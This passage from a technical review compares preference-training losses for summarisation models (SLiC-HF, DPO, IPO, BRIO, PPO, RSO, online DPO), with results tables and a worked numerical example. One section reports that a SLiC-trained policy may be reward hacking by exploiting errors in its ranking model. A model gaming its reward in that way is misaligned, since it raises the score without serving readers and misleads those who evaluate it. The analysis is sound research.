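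As with BRIO, wider beams helped after SLiC training. On CNN/DailyMail, going from greedy search to a beam of 20 lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 45.1 to 44.3 but raised the SLiC model's from 45.7 to 46.9. SLiC also made length normalisation almost unnecessary during decoding. Turning normalisation off lowered the fine-tuned model's combined score by 5.15%, while the SLiC model's gain over the normal fine-tuned model fell only from 3.42% to 3.31%.

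For their final results, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues trained a PEGASUS model with 2 billion parameters using the pairwise loss and the KL regulariser. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. BRIO had reached 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail with a model about a fifth of the size. ROUGE does not measure whether readers would prefer the new summaries.

### Replacing the reference with human preferences

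Zhao, Joshi and colleagues kept the pairwise loss for SLiC-HF but let human preferences decide which summary is better:

$$L_{SLiC\text{-}HF} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{reg} \mid x)$$

The first term pushes the probabilities of the two summaries apart, and the second is cross-entropy on a target summary y_reg, with weight λ. The target can be the reference summary or the best of the model's own candidates. The two choices gave similar results, so the method can also run on documents without a reference summary.

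With δ = 1, the setting in their experiments, a pair meets the margin once the better summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. Pairs that meet the margin have no effect on the loss, as with BRIO's hinge. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair contributes to learning held-out preferences, and under SLiC it assigns exactly zero influence to pairs past the margin.

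Like BRIO, SLiC-HF has no reference model, so its first term directly compares the probabilities the model gives the two summaries. If the SFT model already makes the better summary 20 times as probable as the worse one, that term is zero for the pair from the start of training.

Unlike BRIO's loss, this one also doesn't normalise log-probabilities by length. Suppose people prefer a 45-token summary to a 25-token one, and the model gives every token an average log-probability of −0.8. The totals are −36 and −20, so the log-ratio must rise by 17 to meet the margin. Pairs in which people chose the longer summary therefore tend to stay active for longest.

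### Existing comparisons or new samples

The direct variant of SLiC-HF trains on the human comparisons as they are. It needs no reward model and is almost as easy to implement as fine-tuning. But the TL;DR comparisons are largely off-policy, so their summaries may differ considerably from those the model being trained would write.

The sample-and-rank variant uses the human comparisons to train a judge instead. The SFT model writes several candidate summaries for each post, and the judge ranks them to create new training pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tried two judges, both built on an 11-billion-parameter T5. The reward model scores one summary at a time, using the probability it assigns to the word "Good" as the score. The ranking model compares two summaries and picks the better one.

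The ranking model compares the candidate summaries in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, there are four matches in the first round, two in the second, and a final that decides the best. Each match gives one training pair, for seven in all. Since every candidate comes from the SFT model, sampling and ranking can finish before the policy's training begins, which saves compute compared with PPO.

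For the main experiments, the policy was a T5 with 770 million parameters. The ranking model compared its summaries with the references:

| Training | Mean length (words) | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| SFT, then imitating the human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| SFT, then imitating the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
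| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The reference summaries average 27.1 words. All the SLiC-HF rows use them as the cross-entropy target.

SLiC-HF with the ranking model and imitation of the best sample start from the same SFT model and use the same judge, but their scores differ by 21 points. This suggests that the losing summaries carry much of the useful information, as Rafailov and colleagues also found with DPO.

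The direct variant was less stable than its 82.92% win rate suggests. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint before the summaries grew too long, so the win rate depended on a model that the direct variant is supposed to do without. They suspect that training on summaries from other models caused the growth. The lack of length normalisation may also have contributed, since labellers often prefer longer summaries.

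The sample-and-rank variant trained stably, but its 3-point lead over the direct variant is hard to interpret. The model that measured the lead had also labelled the training pairs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, give further reason for doubt. They trained a T5 policy of the same size on TL;DR, using either the human comparisons or pairs that the SFT model had written and a ranking model had labelled. A third version, called RSO, first filtered the SFT model's samples so that they resembled summaries from the best policy for the penalised reward. Crowd workers saw one summary from each version and picked the best:

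| Source of training pairs | Chosen as best, DPO loss | Chosen as best, hinge loss with reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 21% | 21% |
| SFT samples, ranked | 10% | 11% |
| Filtered samples, ranked (RSO) | 48% | 46% |

Readers chose the model trained on human comparisons about twice as often as the one trained on ordinary ranked samples, and gave it slightly higher quality ratings. The automatic judges had ranked the two models in the opposite order. The losses differ from SLiC-HF's, so the result may not apply to SLiC-HF, but it shows that a better score from a ranker does not guarantee better summaries.

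The tournament can also inflate the win rate measured by the ranker. Winners advance to the next round, so candidates the ranker rates highly appear in more of the training pairs. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' test with DPO's loss and eight candidates, a full tournament raised the ranker win rate to 90.7%, from 88.6% with only the first round. The win rate according to PaLM 2, a large Google model not used to judge the training pairs, stayed at about 68.5%. With many more candidates, however, the tournament improved both win rates.

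### SLiC-HF against OpenAI's PPO summaries

Human raters first compared SLiC-HF with its own baselines on 100 posts. They chose the summary from SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank policy 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the SFT model and the imitation-trained model 5% each. SLiC-HF still did better among summaries of similar length.

For the comparison with PPO, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues did not train a PPO policy, which they considered difficult to implement and tune correctly. They used the summaries that OpenAI had released from the larger policy of Stiennon and colleagues, which has over 6 billion parameters. Raters also compared the two groups' SFT models:

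| Google's T5 model (770 million parameters) | OpenAI's model | Preference | Mean length (words) | Mean quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | 23.7 and 24.6 | 3.59 and 3.48 |
| SLiC-HF with reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% | 38.4 and 33.0 | 3.78 and 3.70 |
| SLiC-HF with ranking model | PPO | 66% to 34% | 36.9 and 33.0 | 3.85 and 3.61 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The 56% for SLiC-HF with a reward model equals the T5 model's share before either side had trained on preferences, which is roughly the result to expect if SLiC-HF and PPO improved their starting models equally.

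Switching from the T5 reward model to the ranking model, which was about 2 percentage points more accurate, raised the preference for SLiC-HF to 66%. The loss and the policy's size stayed the same, so a significant part of the win seems to come from better labels. The T5 reward model and the ranking model were both larger than OpenAI's reward model but had similar accuracy on human comparisons, so size alone probably does not explain the result.

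Zhao, Joshi and colleagues see the ranking model as an advantage of SLiC-HF, because PPO needs a score for each summary and SLiC-HF needs only an order. But PPO could in principle also use a ranking model, by training on scores derived from it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues later derived such scores by comparing each summary with a fixed baseline and taking the log-odds that the summary wins.

Length may account for much of the remaining difference. The SLiC-HF summaries were 4 to 5 words longer than PPO's, and among summaries of similar length, SLiC-HF and PPO performed about equally well. The models also differed in architecture and pretraining, and the PPO outputs were three years old. The comparison shows that a small SLiC-HF policy could match a strong published PPO system on TL;DR, but not which algorithm would do better from the same starting model with the same judge.

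### Bringing back the reference model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues noticed that DPO and SLiC treat a preference pair as a classification problem, with DPO corresponding to logistic regression and SLiC almost to a support vector machine. The main difference left over is that SLiC's log-probabilities are not relative to a reference model. Adding one gives

$$L_{hinge} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta h)$$

where h is DPO's measure of the policy's shift towards the preferred summary. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of convex losses. Unlike the losses for DPO and IPO, this hinge becomes flat once h reaches 1/β.

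Comparing the three losses on TL;DR tests what the reference model contributes. All the policies in the next table have 770 million parameters, and the win rates are against the reference summaries:

| Loss | Pairs | Ranker win rate | PaLM 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | Human comparisons | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Hinge with reference model | Human comparisons | 83.9% | 66.6% |
| DPO | Human comparisons | 84.4% | 67.7% |
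| SLiC | SFT samples, ranked | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Hinge with reference model | SFT samples, ranked | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| DPO | SFT samples, ranked | 88.6% | 69.0% |

SLiC scores highest with the ranker and lowest with PaLM 2 on both kinds of data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the ranker. However, a separate reward model, built on a smaller PaLM 2 and trained on the same human comparisons, also favoured SLiC. The two models trained on those comparisons therefore disagree with the prompted PaLM 2, and the experiment cannot show which better matches readers' preferences.

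These runs also differ from the original SLiC-HF by setting β to 0.05, which for the SLiC loss amounts to a margin of 20 instead of 1, and by leaving out the cross-entropy term. Leaving it out probably made little difference with ranked samples. In a separate test, the PaLM 2 win rate stayed between 67.3% and 67.8% as λ changed from 0 to 500.

SLiC's main term doesn't use a reference model, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) compared SLiC-HF with DPO and an extension of DPO in an experiment on controlling the sentiment of generated text. None of the SLiC-HF runs achieved the best reward for its KL divergence. They all used a margin of 1, though, and a different margin might have done better.

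The name has since come to refer to the version with a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a hinge loss on log-ratios as "the SLiC-HF loss" and implements it with the DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source training library. Later results for "SLiC" may therefore describe DPO with a hinge loss, and the formula shows which version was used.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the hinge version online in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Their 770-million-parameter T5 policy generated two new summaries of each XSum article, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the TL;DR comparisons estimated which one people would prefer. When PaLM 2 compared the trained policies, it chose SLiC over a policy gradient baseline 72.8% of the time, over online DPO 50.7% of the time and over online IPO 39.2% of the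 time.

The baseline was a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. The researchers fixed its settings first, then selected the SLiC, DPO and IPO checkpoints that did best against it, so the comparison with the baseline favours those three methods. The near-tie between SLiC and DPO is more informative, because both had the same starting model, preference model and selection procedure. Replacing DPO's smooth curve with a hinge made no measurable difference when both methods used online data and included a reference model in the loss.

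## The four objectives on the same summaries

Suppose people have read three summaries of one Reddit post and prefer A to B and B to C. The better summaries are also longer. Partway through training, the (invented) figures are as follows:

| Summary | Length (tokens) | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Policy's average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −30 | −29 | +1 | −0.967 |
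| B | 27 | −28 | −27 | +1 | −1.000 |
| C | 18 | −26 | −27 | −1 | −1.500 |

Whether this policy ranks the summaries correctly depends on which column one reads. Training multiplied the probabilities of A and B by about 2.7 and divided C's by the same factor. C is still 7.4 times as probable as A, but A has the highest average log-probability per token and C the lowest. DPO's loss depends on the changes in log-probability, SLiC's on the policy's total log-probabilities, and BRIO's on those totals adjusted for length.

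### Four different updates

For the pair A and C, DPO measures the shift towards the better summary as h = 1 − (−1) = 2. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.2), or 0.598. The update raises A's log-probability and lowers C's with a weight of 0.1 × σ(−0.2) = 0.045.

SLiC with δ = 1 gives a loss of 1 + 29 − 27 = 3, because A's total is 2 below C's when it should be at least 1 above. The weight is 1, as it is for any pair that falls short of the margin. In BRIO with α = 1 and δ = 0.001, the scores are the averages per token. A's score is 0.533 above C's, which exceeds the required margin of 0.002, so the ranking loss is zero.

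The table shows the loss for each pair, with the weight in brackets:

| Pair | DPO | SLiC | BRIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.693 (0.050) | 3 (1) | 0 (0) |
| A over C | 0.598 (0.045) | 3 (1) | 0 (0) |
| B over C | 0.598 (0.045) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |

The losses are on different scales, so SLiC's loss of 3 can't be compared directly with DPO's, which is about a fifth as large. The directions of the updates are more informative. Summed over the three pairs, SLiC's weights raise A by 2, lower C by 2 and leave B unchanged, while DPO's raise A by 0.095, lower C by 0.090 and lower B by 0.005. Apart from their size, the two updates are almost the same. β accounts for about a factor of 10 of the difference in size. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor like this, but it still matters in SLiC-HF because it changes the weight of the ranking term relative to the cross-entropy term.

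BRIO's cross-entropy term is also still active, so BRIO continues to train the policy on the reference summary. The ranking loss is zero, so the order of A, B and C has no further effect on training.

PPO doesn't use the ranking, so B and C play no part in the calculation. Suppose the policy generates A, the reward model scores it 2.0, and the value network had predicted 1.5. A's log-probability is 1 higher than under the reference model, so a KL coefficient of 0.05 reduces the reward to 1.95. If we treat the whole summary as one action, the advantage is 1.95 − 1.5 = 0.45, and the update makes A more probable. If the value network had predicted 2.5, the advantage would have been −0.55 and the update would have made A less probable, even though it is the best of the three summaries.

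### Two ways to allow for length

SLiC's loss is large here mainly because A is long. At the start of training, A's total log-probability under the reference model was 4 below C's, although A had the higher average per token. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each summary. Both totals fall with length, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect of length, but some remains because small per-token differences between the models add up to more over 30 tokens than over 18.

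BRIO instead divides the log-probability by length raised to the power α, so its result depends on α. With these figures, A scores above C if α is over about 0.14, but above B only if α is over about 0.68. Liu and colleagues did not use α = 1 in their main experiments. Their CNN/DailyMail settings, α = 2 and δ = 0.001, would also give a ranking loss of zero. With their XSum settings, α = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, B would score −3.74 and A −3.77, and the loss would be 0.13. A ranking loss of zero can therefore reflect the length correction as much as the policy.

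The effect of length would be easier to see if people had preferred C to A. SLiC's loss for the pair would be zero, since C is already more probable by more than the margin. BRIO's loss would be about 0.53 at α = 1, and DPO's would be 0.798, with a weight of 0.055. Reversing the label therefore reduces SLiC's loss to zero and raises BRIO's from zero, but changes DPO's weight by only about a fifth.

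### One family of losses

DPO, SLiC and BRIO each compute a gap between the scores of two summaries and apply a curve to it. In generalised preference optimisation, Tang and colleagues use the change from the reference model as the score and vary only the curve:

$$L_{GPO} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

The most direct loss would count the pairs with h below zero, but it is flat almost everywhere and so gives no useful gradient. Statisticians have long used smoother curves f instead, and each of these gives a preference loss. The main requirement is that f slopes downwards at h = 0, so that training begins by favouring the better summary.

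The derivation of DPO extends to the whole family. If a reward model is trained with the curve f, the policy that maximises its penalised reward also minimises f(βh). As with DPO, training may not reach that policy.

The next table shows the pair A and C as h grows, with β = 0.1 and u = βh. A positive number is the weight with which an update widens the gap, and a negative number means the update narrows it.

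| Curve | f(u) | Method | h = 2 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | DPO | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC with reference model | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | IPO | 0.160 | 0.080 | −0.040 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵘ | – | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | – | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + eᵘ)² | – | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

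Beyond h = 10, only the logistic, exponential and Savage curves keep widening the gap, and their weights shrink as h grows. The Savage curve isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses. It flattens out when a pair is far in the wrong order, so a mislabelled pair has less influence on it than on the others.

Values of β aren't comparable between curves, or even between papers on IPO. Tang and colleagues' squared loss has its target at h = 1/β, while the original IPO loss has it at h = 1/(2β), so their version needs twice the β for the same target.

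To compare how strongly the curves hold the policy back, they approximate the loss near the start of training:

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

The middle term rewards a shift towards the better summary. The last term penalises a shift in either direction, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The strength of the last term relative to the middle one is β times |f''(0)/f'(0)|. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for DPO's logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β to restrain the policy equally at first. For the hinge loss the ratio is zero, so nothing restrains the policy until h reaches 1/β.

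On the TL;DR data, the choice of curve made little difference once β was well chosen. Tang and colleagues trained policies with all six curves for 20,000 steps at a range of β values, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the checkpoints. Each curve reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. This gap is larger than the factor of two given by the approximation, which holds only early in training. When PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries instead, all the curves did best with β between 0.1 and 1, again with similar best results.

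### Restraint on the data or on the policy's own summaries

Tang and colleagues show that the squared term in the approximation has the same gradient as PPO's KL penalty if the summaries in that term come from the current policy. In offline training, they come from the dataset, which in the example means only A, B and C.

Tang and colleagues tracked the squared term and the KL divergence while training policies with the squared loss on the TL;DR comparisons. At large β the two rose together, each growing about a hundredfold over part of training, with the KL divergence going from roughly 0.3 to 30. At small β the squared term grew quickly and became a poor proxy for the KL divergence. Both are zero at the reference model, where the policy starts, so the offline losses control the KL divergence better early on than after the policy has moved far away.

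### Learning from one summary or from two

DPO, BRIO and SLiC directly adjust the probabilities of both summaries in a pair. Calandriello and colleagues call such methods contrastive and list PPO-style training as non-contrastive, because it adjusts only the probability of the summary it has sampled. They argue that contrastive methods may use data more efficiently, and give a condition under which these methods have less noisy gradients.

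PPO's update after sampling A can still change C's probability, because both summaries' probabilities depend on the same parameters, but the update doesn't compare the two summaries. PPO is also unlikely to sample C itself, since a log-probability of −27 means about one chance in 500 billion. In practice, PPO lowers C's probability by sampling other summaries that share its words or faults, provided the reward model scores them poorly.

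Reinforcement learning can also compare summaries if it samples more than one for each post. Suppose the policy wrote both A and C, and the reward model gave C a score of 0. C's log-probability is 1 lower than under the reference model, so the KL term adds 0.05. RLOO would compare the penalised rewards of 1.95 and 0.05, giving advantages of +1.9 for A and −1.9 for C. The update would raise A's probability and lower C's with equal weight, as DPO's does. But the weight would come from the reward gap, so it would shrink as the policy learned the preference only if the KL term grew to offset that gap.

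Calandriello and colleagues found an exact match of this kind for online IPO. Its average gradient equals that of a policy gradient method in which the policy competes against itself, with the probability of winning as its reward and a KL penalty. They proved a weaker connection for online DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, online DPO's average update is zero at the policy that maximises PPO's penalised reward. Much of the gap between the PPO and DPO calculations in the example therefore comes from which summaries each method trains on.

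### Two losses called SLiC

In SLiC-HF, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues applied the hinge to raw log-probabilities, as in the worked example. Tang and colleagues' family of losses applies it to changes in log-probability from a reference model.

Writing g for the reference model's log-probability of the better summary minus that of the worse one, the two versions stop at different points:

$$\text{raw log-probabilities: } h \ge \delta - g \qquad\qquad \text{with a reference model: } h \ge \frac{1}{\beta}$$

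For A and C, g is −4. With δ = 1, the raw version stops at h = 5, and with β = 0.1, the version with a reference model stops at h = 10. If the labels were reversed, g would be +4 and the raw version would stop immediately, while the reference-model version would still need to reach h = 10. The raw version always puts the better summary ahead before it stops, but the reference-model version can stop before correcting the order if g is below −1/β.

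Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the second version, called the raw loss "hinge" and the new one "hinge-norm". Calandriello and colleagues then called the version with a reference model "the SLiC loss". Tang and colleagues also list that version under SLiC and cite the SLiC-HF paper. They note that they leave out the paper's supervised term, but don't mention that the main term has changed.

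Later work on TL;DR uses the name in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with a loss they call SLiC-HF, which includes the reference model. They found that DPO and SLiC performed similarly, but they were comparing a logistic curve and a hinge applied to the same quantity. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, also used this version. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and β = 0.1 for both losses, they report offline win rates of 74.0% for SLiC and 72.0% for DPO. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across three runs, and the model that judged the summaries had also labelled the training pairs, so the 2-point difference is not evidence that a hinge is better.

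Surveys and overviews also differ. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write "(normalized) SLiC-HF" when they group the method with DPO, which at least marks the change. *RainbowPO* (2024), which breaks preference losses into components, keeps the raw form. It describes the cross-entropy term's target as text generated by the reference model, which is only one of the two options in the original paper.

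Whether the loss includes a reference model can affect results more than whether it uses a hinge or a logistic curve. On TL;DR, Liu, Zhao and colleagues' judges disagreed about whether adding the reference model to the hinge helped. On a dialogue dataset, however, all three judges gave the hinge without a reference model the lowest win rate of the three losses, regardless of the source of training pairs. With human comparisons as the training pairs, PaLM 2 preferred responses from the model trained with this loss to the reference responses 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the hinge with a reference model and 24% for DPO.

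## What data and computing each method needs

The worked example began with three summaries and a ranking. In practice, a person or a model has to write the summaries, and a person, a metric or a model has to compare them. These two steps account for much of the difference in the data and computing each method needs.

All the methods start from an SFT model, so the table counts only what they need after that:

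| Method | Human comparisons | Reference summaries | Summaries per document | Judge | Sampling from the model | Networks in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes, to train the reward model | No | 1 at a time | Reward model | Throughout training | 4 |
| DPO | Yes, as training pairs | No | 2 | None | None | 2 |
| BRIO | No | Yes | 16 | ROUGE or another metric | Before training | 1 |
| SLiC | No | Yes | Several | Hidden-state similarity | Before training | 1, or 2 with the KL term |
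| SLiC-HF, direct | Yes, as training pairs | Yes, for cross-entropy | 2 | None, except to choose a checkpoint | None | 1 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | Yes, to train the judge | Optional | 8 | Ranking or reward model | Before training | 1 |
| Online DPO | Only if the judge learns from them | No | 2 at a time | Reward model or language model | Throughout training | 3 |

DPO uses its reference model only to compute the log-probabilities of a fixed set of summaries. These log-probabilities never change, so a training program can compute them once, store them, and then keep only the policy in memory. Online DPO can't do this because it generates new summaries during training.

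BRIO needs the least new data. It raised ROUGE scores with as few as 100 training articles, but it depends on good reference summaries. The methods based on human preferences need tens of thousands of comparisons.

### Memory and speed

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues compare the computing needs of SLiC-HF with those of PPO as Stiennon and colleagues ran it in 2020. If the policy has p parameters, PPO keeps 4p in memory and updates 2p at each step, because its value network is as large as its policy. SLiC-HF keeps and updates only p, which cuts the memory needed for weights fourfold. Training also needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and PPO needs about twice as much of this because it trains two networks instead of one. The overall memory saving is therefore between twofold and fourfold.

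PPO also involves more waiting, because it samples summaries in batches of 512 and updates the policy before starting the next batch. A million summaries therefore take nearly 2,000 rounds. SLiC-HF samples a similar number, eight for each training post, but they all come from the SFT model, so many machines can generate them at once. It can also encode each post once and reuse the encoding for all eight summaries, which saves more computation when documents are long.

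These figures are counts, not timings, and the memory figures leave out the ranking model. That model had 11 billion parameters, compared with 770 million for the policy, and smaller T5 models did not train reliably as judges. Ranking eight candidates takes seven comparisons per post, or about 860,000 across the dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment needs hardware that can train the 11-billion-parameter ranking model as well as the policy.

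Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suggest using the memory that SLiC-HF saves to train a larger policy. Their results favour this over sampling more candidates:

| Model | Candidates per post | Ranker win rate | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 770 million | – | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| SFT, 11 billion | – | 62.3% | 24.1 |
| SLiC-HF, 770 million | 8 | 86.2% | 38.0 |
| SLiC-HF, 770 million | 64 | 86.4% | 40.5 |
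| SLiC-HF, 11 billion | 8 | 96.1% | 36.9 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 takes eight times as much sampling and nine times as many comparisons, and raises the win rate by 0.2 points. Using the larger policy raises it by almost 10 points and makes the summaries slightly shorter. These win rates come from the same ranking model that labelled the training pairs, and the human evaluations covered only the smaller policy.

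### Choosing better pairs before training

DPO's derivation works for preference pairs from any source, but the source affects what a policy learns from a limited number of them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the pairs should ideally come from π*, the best policy for the penalised reward, because DPO is meant to estimate that distribution. Nobody can sample from π* directly, so their method, RSO, approximates it by filtering summaries from the SFT model.

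RSO samples 64 candidates for each post. Each candidate's reward is the log-odds, according to an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, that it beats a baseline summary. RSO then keeps a candidate with probability

$$P(\text{keep } y) = \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet kept. It repeats this step until it has eight. The rule follows from the factor exp(r/β) in the formula for π*.

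With β = 0.5, as in the main experiments, the highest-scoring candidate always stays. A candidate that scores half a point less stays 37% of the time, and one that scores 2 points less stays 2% of the time. A very large β keeps everything, as in ordinary sampling. A β near zero keeps only the highest scorers, so any error in the ranking model passes straight into the training data. In theory DPO's loss should use the same β, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues tuned the loss's β separately and found that 0.05 worked best.

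They trained a policy with 770 million parameters for each combination of three losses and three sources of pairs. The table shows how often a separate reward model, which had not labelled any of the pairs, preferred each policy's summaries to the references:

| Loss | Human comparisons | SFT samples, ranked | Filtered samples, ranked (RSO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.1% | 78.1% | 82.2% |
| Hinge with reference model | 76.4% | 76.6% | 83.5% |
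| SLiC | 79.8% | 80.2% | 84.4% |

The last two columns use the same posts and labeller, so the gain of 4 to 7 points comes from filtering. With filtered pairs, the best and worst losses are only about 2 points apart. In PaLM 2's evaluation, filtering added only 2 to 3 points, and the gap between the losses was about the same. Readers favoured filtering more strongly, choosing the RSO policy's summaries more than four times as often as those of the policy trained on unfiltered samples.

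Readers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to the one trained on unfiltered samples from the SFT model, possibly because the TL;DR comparisons include summaries from policies that had already learned from feedback, which are better than most of what an SFT model writes. On a dialogue dataset, people preferred the policy trained on unfiltered samples.

On TL;DR, the source of the pairs also mattered less for a larger policy. An 11-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO's loss had a PaLM 2 win rate of 85.0% with human comparisons, 85.7% with SFT samples and 86.0% with filtered samples. On dialogue the differences remained large, with win rates of 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%.

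RSO does all its sampling before training, drawing 64 summaries for each of 117,000 posts. That is about 7.5 million summaries, whereas the 2020 PPO runs sampled a million. But RSO needs fewer training pairs. Four pairs per post gave a PaLM 2 win rate of 71.9%, compared with 71.1% for the 63 pairs per post from a full tournament among all 64 candidates.

### Sampling and labelling during training

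RSO's pairs become out of date as the policy changes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaced them continually. At every training step, the policy wrote two new summaries of each post, and a prompted language model chose between them. The policy was an extra-small version of PaLM 2, and the labeller was the large version, which saw each pair in both orders. For the offline runs, they trained the same policy on the human comparisons. Human raters then compared the online and offline versions on TL;DR:

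| Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean quality, online and offline (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| SLiC, with reference model | 71% | 27% | 2% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

The online runs differ from the offline ones in two ways, because the summaries are newer and the labels come from PaLM 2 instead of people. To see how much the labeller matters, Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO with smaller labellers. Gemini Pro, another Google model, compared the results with three other policies:

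| Labeller for online DPO | Win rate against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning from human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, extra small | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2, small | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2, large | 95% | 82% | 87% |

When the labeller was the same size as the policy, online DPO lost nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with offline DPO. Human raters scored the two almost equally, with means of 3.41 and 3.46. The benefit of fresh summaries therefore depended on the quality of the labels, and much of the advantage in the first table probably comes from the large labeller.

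Xu and colleagues kept the labeller fixed. In their TL;DR experiments, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy learned from 10,000 pairs of its own summaries, all labelled by one reward model. In the offline runs, the SFT model wrote every pair before training began. In the on-policy runs, the current policy wrote new pairs at each step. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries, averaged over three runs:

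| Loss | Offline | On-policy | On-policy, with a moving reference model (BPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| IPO | 68.5% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| SLiC, with reference model | 74.0% | 82.6% | 90.1% |

With the same number of labels, training on summaries sampled from the current model (on-policy data) raised the win rate by 5 to 15 points. This is the clearest test of on-policy data, but the model that labelled the summaries also judged the results, so human judges might find a smaller improvement.

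BPO, Xu and colleagues' own method, uses whichever version of the policy generated the current pairs as its reference model. This limits how far the policy moves from its latest samples, as clipping does in PPO, but nothing keeps it near the SFT model. A better but fixed reference model did not bring the same gain. Xu and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and had to train five sets together and merge them to stop the policy from deteriorating early in training.

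Sampling new summaries at every step is impractical when people do the labelling, so Xu and colleagues tried BPO with two rounds, labelling half the pairs at the start and half midway through training. With DPO's loss, the win rate was 80.2%, compared with 72.0% for one round with the same total number of labels. The second round also updated the reference model, so the gain does not come from fresh summaries alone.

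### How old the samples can be

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues measured how well several methods learn from summaries written by an earlier version of the policy. They relabelled the TL;DR comparisons with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from Huang and colleagues' PPO reproduction, then trained a smaller reward model on the new labels. They used the smaller model to train the policies and the larger one to evaluate them.

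Each run used about 130,000 summaries in batches of 512. The researchers varied the age of the summaries by sampling N batches at once and then making N updates. At N = 1 every batch comes from the current policy, while at N = 64 the last batch comes from a policy 63 updates old.

With fresh samples, PPO performed best, ahead of RLOO and online DPO. It did almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N increased further. Older samples slowed PPO's progress per update but did not worsen the trade-off between its win rate and its drift from the SFT model.

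Online DPO was much more robust to old samples. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate than PPO with less drift, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. RLOO's performance dropped sharply, even though the researchers had modified it to handle old samples. To test whether DPO's advantage comes only from sampling two summaries per post, they also trained a policy to imitate the better of the two. Its performance also fell with old samples, so DPO's advantage seems to come from contrasting the better summary with the worse one.

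Larger policies were less sensitive to the age of the samples. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with online DPO did nearly as well at N = 64 as at its best setting. Increasing the size of the reward model did not reduce this sensitivity.

A method that still works with old samples can run asynchronously, with some GPUs generating new summaries while others train on the previous batch. Each group can use software suited to its task. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a library built for generating text did so 12 times as fast as a standard training library. Asynchronous training was about 25% faster for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR, with the same win rate, and about 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

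PPO can also run this way, since using samples that are one update old barely affects it. Part of SLiC-HF's speed advantage therefore comes from how researchers ran PPO in 2020, when they alternated between sampling and training.

### What remains of DPO's cost advantage

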